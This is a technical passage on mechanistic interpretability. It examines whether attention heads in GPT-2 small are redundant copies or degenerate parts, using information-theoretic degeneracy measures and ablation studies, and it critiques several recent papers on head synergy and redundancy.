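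However, this calculation doesn't depend on how the heads work inside. Dropout disables parts independently of one another, so a copy protects the model as well as a different kind of part would. In the village, dropout corresponds to ordinary wear, which a second pump guards against well, and not to a power cut or a casting flaw. Dropout may therefore explain why a model has spares, but not why they would be degenerate rather than redundant. Dropout in transformers also usually switches off individual numbers or attention weights, not whole heads, and McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout.

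### A test for divergence

To decide between the relations, researchers could find heads that match on one task and test them on inputs where their mechanisms should give different results. Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest suitable inputs. By substituting the S-inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences, the team could separately reverse the two signals those heads send, the position of the first "John" and the name itself. The logit difference was 3.55 with both signals intact, 1.77 with the name signal reversed, −0.99 with the position signal reversed and −3.16 with both reversed. It was roughly

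2.31 S_pos + 0.99 S_name,

where each S is 1 for an intact signal and −1 for a reversed one.

The same experiment could measure each head's direct contribution. Suppose a name mover contributes 0.6 S_pos + 0.2 S_name and a backup contributes 0.2 S_pos + 0.6 S_name. On ordinary sentences, where both signals equal 1, each head contributes 0.8, so they look interchangeable. With the position signal reversed, the name mover contributes −0.4 and the backup 0.4, so they favour different names. If the backup were a copy of the name mover, the two heads would have the same coefficients and their contributions would still match.

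Researchers should test each head with the other name movers and backups removed, since otherwise a later head might differ only because an earlier one had acted first. Because the backups are weaker, it would be reasonable to compare the ratio of the two coefficients as well as their size. Researchers would also need to choose the matching pairs on one set of sentences and measure them again on new ones. Some pairs will match by chance in the first set and differ in the second even without a change of context, so only divergence beyond that amount would count.

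A second kind of input adds a clause about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the clause in which John gives her something, so both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues found that such sentences reduced the logit difference to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23 percent of the time. When the extra clause was about John instead, the figures were 3.64 and 0.4 percent. A head that tracks the subjects of clauses, as 9.7 seems to, should respond to the new clause differently from a head that detects names occurring only once.

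Researchers could test more directly whether heads 9.6 and 9.9 are redundant by overwriting the weights of 9.9 with those of 9.6 and running the model on a wide range of text. Both heads get the same input and their outputs are added together, so if they are copies, the model's predictions will not change. If they are near copies, the predictions should get slightly worse, but by much less than when 9.9 receives the weights of another head in its layer. The texts on which the predictions got worse would show where the two heads behave differently.

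## Whether the measures can be computed for a transformer

Nobody seems to have published a value of D_N for a trained transformer. One obstacle is that there are too many subsets of components to measure them all, though random sampling largely solves this. Another is the difficulty of estimating how much information each subset gives about the output, which remains even with sampling.

### Subsets and states

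GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 2^144, or about 2 × 10^43, subsets, too many to evaluate individually. Albert, DasGupta and colleagues (2011) raise this objection in *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy* for a network of 100 nodes, which already has more than 10^30 subsets. But D_N uses only the average information at each subset size, which can be estimated from a random sample. With up to 100 subsets of each size, 144 heads require about 14,300 subsets. If the information from subsets of one size has a standard deviation of 0.5 bits, each average has a standard error of 0.05 bits, and together these errors shift D_N by about 0.6 bits. The information from the whole system must be estimated more precisely because it enters the formula at every size, so an error of 0.02 bits there shifts D_N by 1.4 bits.

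Albert and colleagues avoid the subsets by measuring the wiring. They remove as many connections as they can while ensuring that each node can still reach every node it could reach before, and report the fraction removed. This works for networks with thousands of nodes, but it would not be very informative about a transformer, where each head can influence every head in every later layer. Only the connections between neighbouring layers have to stay, so the heads of GPT-2 small would score 1 − 2/12, or 0.83, both before and after training.

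Estimating the information is harder, because each added on-off unit doubles the number of joint states. Kocaoglu and Alexander used ten nodes, which have 1,024 joint states, and 990 time steps per simulation. When they tried networks of 100 nodes, the estimated entropy stopped rising once they perturbed more than about 20 nodes, probably because an entropy estimated by counting states can't exceed the logarithm of the number of observations, and log₂ 990 is 9.95 bits. Visiting every state of 100 nodes once would take at least 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, steps. They conclude that calculating degeneracy this way is infeasible even for moderately sized networks.

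Too few observations also bias D_N towards the score for copies. If someone tosses 30 coins, then one more coin, and repeats this 1,000 times, the 30 coins will almost certainly never land in the same pattern twice. Each pattern therefore occurs with only one result of the extra coin. The information estimated from these counts would be nearly one bit, even though the 30 coins have no effect on the extra one. In the same way, every large group of components would seem to give all the information about the output, as every group of copies does.

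There is a way to avoid counting the joint states of the heads, but it restricts the experiment. Mutual information can also be written as

I(X;O) = H(O) − H(O|X),

where H(O|X) is the uncertainty about the output that remains when X is known. With a fixed prompt and noise in one subset of heads, nothing but the noise can change a transformer's output. If the researcher sorts the output into a few bins, H(O|X) is zero, and the information is simply the entropy of the binned output. A few hundred runs per subset are enough to estimate that. Kocaoglu and Alexander couldn't use this shortcut because their networks carried their state from one step to the next. It also stops being useful for a transformer if the output is large, such as the logits of all possible tokens.

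### The elements, the output and the noise

The elements could be neurons, heads or whole layers. Paclet and Duprat recommend grouping the parameters of a large model into a few blocks, but warn that this hides any redundancy or synergy inside a block and changes the value of D_N. If researchers treated the name movers as one block and the backups as another, D_N would be half of R, so it couldn't distinguish degeneracy from redundancy.

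The output limits how much information can be measured. A choice between two names carries at most 1 bit, and a token from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 carries at most 15.6 bits. The actual amount can be far smaller. For example, the intact model prefers the correct name in 99.3 percent of sentences, so whether it prefers the correct name has an entropy of only 0.06 bits. The logit difference is more informative because it also reflects changes that don't alter the model's answer.

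But a logit difference is a continuous number, and if one head's activity determines it exactly, the mutual information can be infinite. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Shannon invariants* that deterministic networks with continuous activations can, at least in theory, transmit unlimited information. The usual remedies are to add noise or to round the activations to a few levels. Paclet and Duprat note that without one, the estimate would keep growing as researchers collected more data. They add weak noise to the elements not under test, and want researchers to report how strong it is relative to the main noise.

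These remedies make the values finite but somewhat arbitrary. Halving the bin width adds about 1 bit to the information from every subset that moves the logit difference across many bins. For eleven heads, this raises R by about 10 bits and D_N by about 5, although the model has not changed. As the bins get finer, the differences between subsets become small compared with the total, and every system approaches the pattern of exact copies. Values are therefore comparable only when they are computed with the same bins.

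Tononi and his colleagues avoided binning by assuming a linear system with Gaussian noise, which allowed them to calculate entropies from variances and covariances. If noise in a subset gives the logit difference a variance S, and the measurement noise has variance N, the information is

½ log₂(1 + S/N).

Estimating information from covariances can fail badly for a transformer. Suppose a head attends less to "Mary" whichever way the noise pushes it, so the logit difference falls by the same amount either way. The noise then has no correlation with the logit difference, and the covariance estimate gives zero information even though the noise fully determines the logit difference. Other estimators, based on the distances between data points, don't assume a shape for the distribution, but they need much more data as the number of dimensions grows.

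The size of the noise matters too. The 1999 procedure gave every element noise of the same variance, but noise that hardly affects a name mover could overwhelm a backup, whose contribution is much smaller. Replacing each head's output with one it produced on another sentence would be better, because it keeps every head within its normal range. But if the outputs come from different sentences, they may form a combination that the model never produces. Paclet and Duprat advise keeping the noise small enough that the system still shows the same kind of behaviour.

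### A protocol for eleven heads

The three name movers and eight backups form 2^11 − 1 = 2,047 non-empty subsets, few enough to test them all. For each subset, a researcher would fix a prompt and replace each head's output with its output on a random sentence of the same structure, chosen separately for each head. Later components would recompute their outputs. The researcher would record the logit difference, sort it into one of eight bins chosen in advance, and repeat the whole procedure 200 times with new random sentences. The entropy of the binned values is the information from that subset for that prompt. Averaging over 30 prompts gives the values needed for R and D_N.

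With eight bins the information can't exceed 3 bits, and an entropy estimate from 200 repetitions is too low by only about 0.025 bits. The whole experiment requires about 12 million runs. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, tested all 1,024 subsets of ten heads from the same circuit, with 30 prompts in each of five samples, in about 21 minutes on one processor. At that speed, the 12 million runs would take about 28 hours.

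Albert and colleagues object that R is a single number and doesn't show which elements are redundant. The protocol would largely meet this objection because it produces a value for every subset, so one can calculate R for each of the 55 pairs and 165 triples of heads.

A larger version, with all 144 heads and a sample of subsets, would take about eight days at the same speed and would probably be less informative. Noise in a few dozen heads at once may well ruin the answer, and then most of the larger subsets would look equally important.

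### What a high score would mean

D_N can be high for copies, so a high value from the eleven heads wouldn't show that they are degenerate. Transformers pose a further problem because the outputs of their heads add together. Suppose noise in each of the eleven heads gives the logit difference a variance of 15, and the measurement noise has a variance of 1. By the Gaussian formula, each head gives 2 bits and all eleven give 3.69. R is then 18.3 bits and D_N is 12.1, about two thirds of the highest value possible for that total. The calculation uses only the size of each head's effect, so eleven copies, eleven different heads, and eleven heads that never compensate for each other would all get the same score.

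It is also the same whether a head raises or lowers the logit difference. Noise in head 10.7, which suppresses copied names, would count as overlapping with noise in a name mover, even though the two heads have opposite effects. Recording several logits would help to some extent, because two heads that wrote in perpendicular directions would give separate information, and R for the pair would be zero. But R would then mostly reflect how closely the heads' directions match, which is easier to measure from the weights.

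Compensation between heads could even lower the score. When noise disturbs the name movers in the intact model, the backups may compensate and keep the logit difference fairly steady, so the name movers seem to give little information. Replacing the backups' small outputs with other small outputs also changes little. Disturbing both groups could have a much larger effect, which the measures would record as synergy. Gong and colleagues found this pattern with ablation. Removing all eleven heads together did almost twice as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. For a random set of eleven heads, the joint effect was roughly equal to the sum of the separate ones.

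The starting state therefore matters, as it did for the lamp with two switches. Researchers could run the protocol once from the intact model and once with the heads outside the tested subset held at their averages. If the heads merely added their contributions, R would be about the same in both runs. A clearly higher R in the second run would be evidence of compensation, but it would still be unclear whether the compensating heads were copies.

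A simpler calculation can reveal how widely an overlap spreads. Gutknecht and colleagues study R under the name "redundancy-synergy index" and add a companion measure, which is the total information minus the sum of what is lost when each element is left out in turn:

DRSI = I(X;O) − Σ_j [I(X;O) − I(X_−j;O)],

where X_−j stands for all the elements except j. Dividing R and DRSI by n gives the terms of D_N for single elements and for groups that lack only one element. For the four copied switch panels, R is 6 and DRSI is 2, while for the ring both are 4. In general, R is n − 1 times as large as DRSI for exact copies, and the two are equal if every piece of information comes from exactly two elements. All 144 heads would require only 289 information values, one for each head alone, one for each group without one head, and one for the total.

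Even this comparison doesn't distinguish copies from different parts whose functions overlap completely. A pump, a tank and a well that could each supply the whole village would give the same two numbers as three identical pumps.

Gutknecht and colleagues tested their approach on networks that aren't transformers. One was a small handwritten-digit classifier with five neurons in each of the layers they compared. During training, information about the digit became available from more neurons, and less of it depended on any particular one. In a larger network that reconstructed images of faces, with 128 units in its narrowest layer, no information depended on any single unit. This may be partly because any 127 units could distinguish all the images in the limited set used.

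### Decomposing information between pairs of heads

R is the balance between redundancy and synergy, so it would help to measure each separately. Partial information decomposition attempts this by dividing the information that several sources give about a target into unique, redundant and synergistic parts. The number of parts grows from four with two sources to 18 with three and 7,828,352 with six. Riedl and Rosas consider the full calculation intractable for six or more sources in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026).

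There is also no agreed definition of the redundant part. Suppose the sources are two separate coins and the target is the pair of results. A common definition, given by Riedl and Rosas, takes the smaller of the two sources' information about the target, which here is 1 bit even though the coins are independent. They note that outside certain cases this is better treated as an upper bound. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) instead derives a redundancy of zero whenever an intervention makes the sources independent. Similarly, R can't be positive when all the elements vary independently. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) decomposes the effects of interventions instead of mutual information, but acknowledges the same ambiguity.

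In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026), Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues applied a version of this method to pairs of heads in several recent language models. While a model generated 100 tokens, they recorded the length of each head's output vector at every token. They then decomposed how well each pair's activity predicted its activity at the next token. Heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, and those in the early and late layers were mostly redundant. In a model with saved versions from different stages of training, this pattern was absent at first and emerged gradually.

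Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also found that removing the most synergistic heads first changed the models' behaviour more than removing heads in random order. On a test of mathematical problems, noise in the most synergistic quarter of the heads did the most damage, and noise in the redundant heads did the least. They interpret this as what one would expect if redundancy provides robustness. But disrupting a head can also do little harm because the head contributes little to the task. The random heads came from the whole model, so the first result may partly reflect the importance of the middle layers.

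The method can't distinguish copied heads from degenerate ones. Vector length doesn't show what a head writes, so a head that strongly favours "Mary" and another that strongly favours "John" at the same moments could look alike. The target is also the heads' own future activity, not the model's answer. Riedl and Rosas (Rosas also co-wrote the original study) point out that cloned parts can provide only redundant information, but redundant information doesn't imply cloned parts, because different heads may become active together for many reasons. They also stress that the original study measured synergy only between pairs, and that researchers have to choose the parts, the target and the definition of redundancy. In *Translating Measures onto Mechanisms*, Rebbin, Down and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint about neuroscience, where functional interpretations of synergy and redundancy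 often go beyond what the arguments support.

### Negative interactions between three heads

In *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, Bouchaffra (2026) reports redundancy within groups of three attention heads in GPT-2, BERT (an older language model) and a small Llama model. For 500 mathematical problems, Bouchaffra recorded which position each head attended to most and calculated the entropy of these records for single heads, pairs and triples. Every interaction among three heads was negative, which Bouchaffra interprets as redundancy.

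Judging by the reported values, 500 problems were probably too few. If a head's record is different for every problem, its estimated entropy is ln 500, or 6.215 nats, and any pair or triple that includes it has the same estimated entropy. The mutual information of two such heads is then also 6.215, the value Bouchaffra reports for nearly every pair in BERT's first layer. Three such heads would score −6.215.

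In GPT-2's first layer, head 1 has a lower entropy than the others, and the values for pairs range from about 5.4 to 6.2. The reported triple is heads 0, 1 and 2, with a score of −5.403. This is the score to expect if heads 0 and 2 had a different record for every problem and head 1 had an entropy of about 5.4. These values therefore seem to result from the sample size and would appear even if the heads were unrelated.

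Bouchaffra also removed the 20% of GPT-2's heads with the lowest scores, which harmed its predictions less than removing a random 20%. This suggests the scores help identify dispensable heads, but it doesn't support the claim about redundancy. The score calculation doesn't use any model output, so it can't show whether the heads have the same function.

### Interactions measured by ablation

Aghilar and colleagues work directly with the logit difference. For each of their 1,024 subsets, they kept the heads in the subset and ablated the rest of the ten by replacing them with their averages. They then calculated how much each head raised the logit difference when they added it to each combination of the other nine. A head's redundancy score is its gain with the other nine ablated, minus its lowest gain in any combination. Its synergy score is its highest gain minus its gain with the other nine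 ablated. Name mover 9.6, for example, raised the logit difference by 0.15 when the other nine were ablated but lowered it by 1.21 in the worst combination, so its redundancy score is about 1.37.

These scores measure how a head's value depends on the other heads, not whether the heads do the same work. In a larger analysis of 26 heads, the two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, have the highest redundancy scores (3.07 and 2.70). Head 10.7 raised the logit difference by 1.05 when the other heads were ablated and lowered it by 2.02 in the worst combination. One would expect this change from raising to lowering in a head that suppresses copying. The six heads labelled as backups have an average redundancy score of only 0.07. These figures hardly support the claim by Aghilar and colleagues that their method separates redundant backup heads from synergistic pairs.

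The scores for pairs are also hard to interpret. Aghilar and colleagues describe the name movers as mainly redundant with each other, but in the analysis of ten heads, the name movers' average synergy (0.27) is higher than their average redundancy (0.17). In the larger analysis, which counts head 10.10 as a fourth name mover, the averages are 0.20 and 0.24. Among the ten heads, the pair with the highest redundancy score is duplicate token head 3.0 and induction head 5.5. These heads find the position of the repeated name by different routes, so their relation is better described as degeneracy.

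However, the same experiment provides a good test for copies. If heads 9.6 and 9.9, which share a layer, were exact copies, exchanging them would make no difference. Keeping 9.6 and ablating 9.9 would give the same logit difference as the reverse, whatever the other heads were doing. Each head would therefore have the same gains, but Aghilar and colleagues found clear differences:

| Change in logit difference from adding the head | 9.6 | 9.9 |
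|---|---|---|
| Other nine heads ablated | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| Lowest in any combination | −1.21 | −0.27 |
| Highest in any combination | 0.19 | 0.53 |

These differences are much larger than the variation between the five samples of prompts. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 are therefore not exact copies, although their similar queries and keys had left that possibility open. Degeneracy is the more likely relation, since both heads copy names but their effects differ when other heads are missing. The test can rule out redundancy but can't confirm it, because two heads that matched in every combination might still behave differently on another kind of text.
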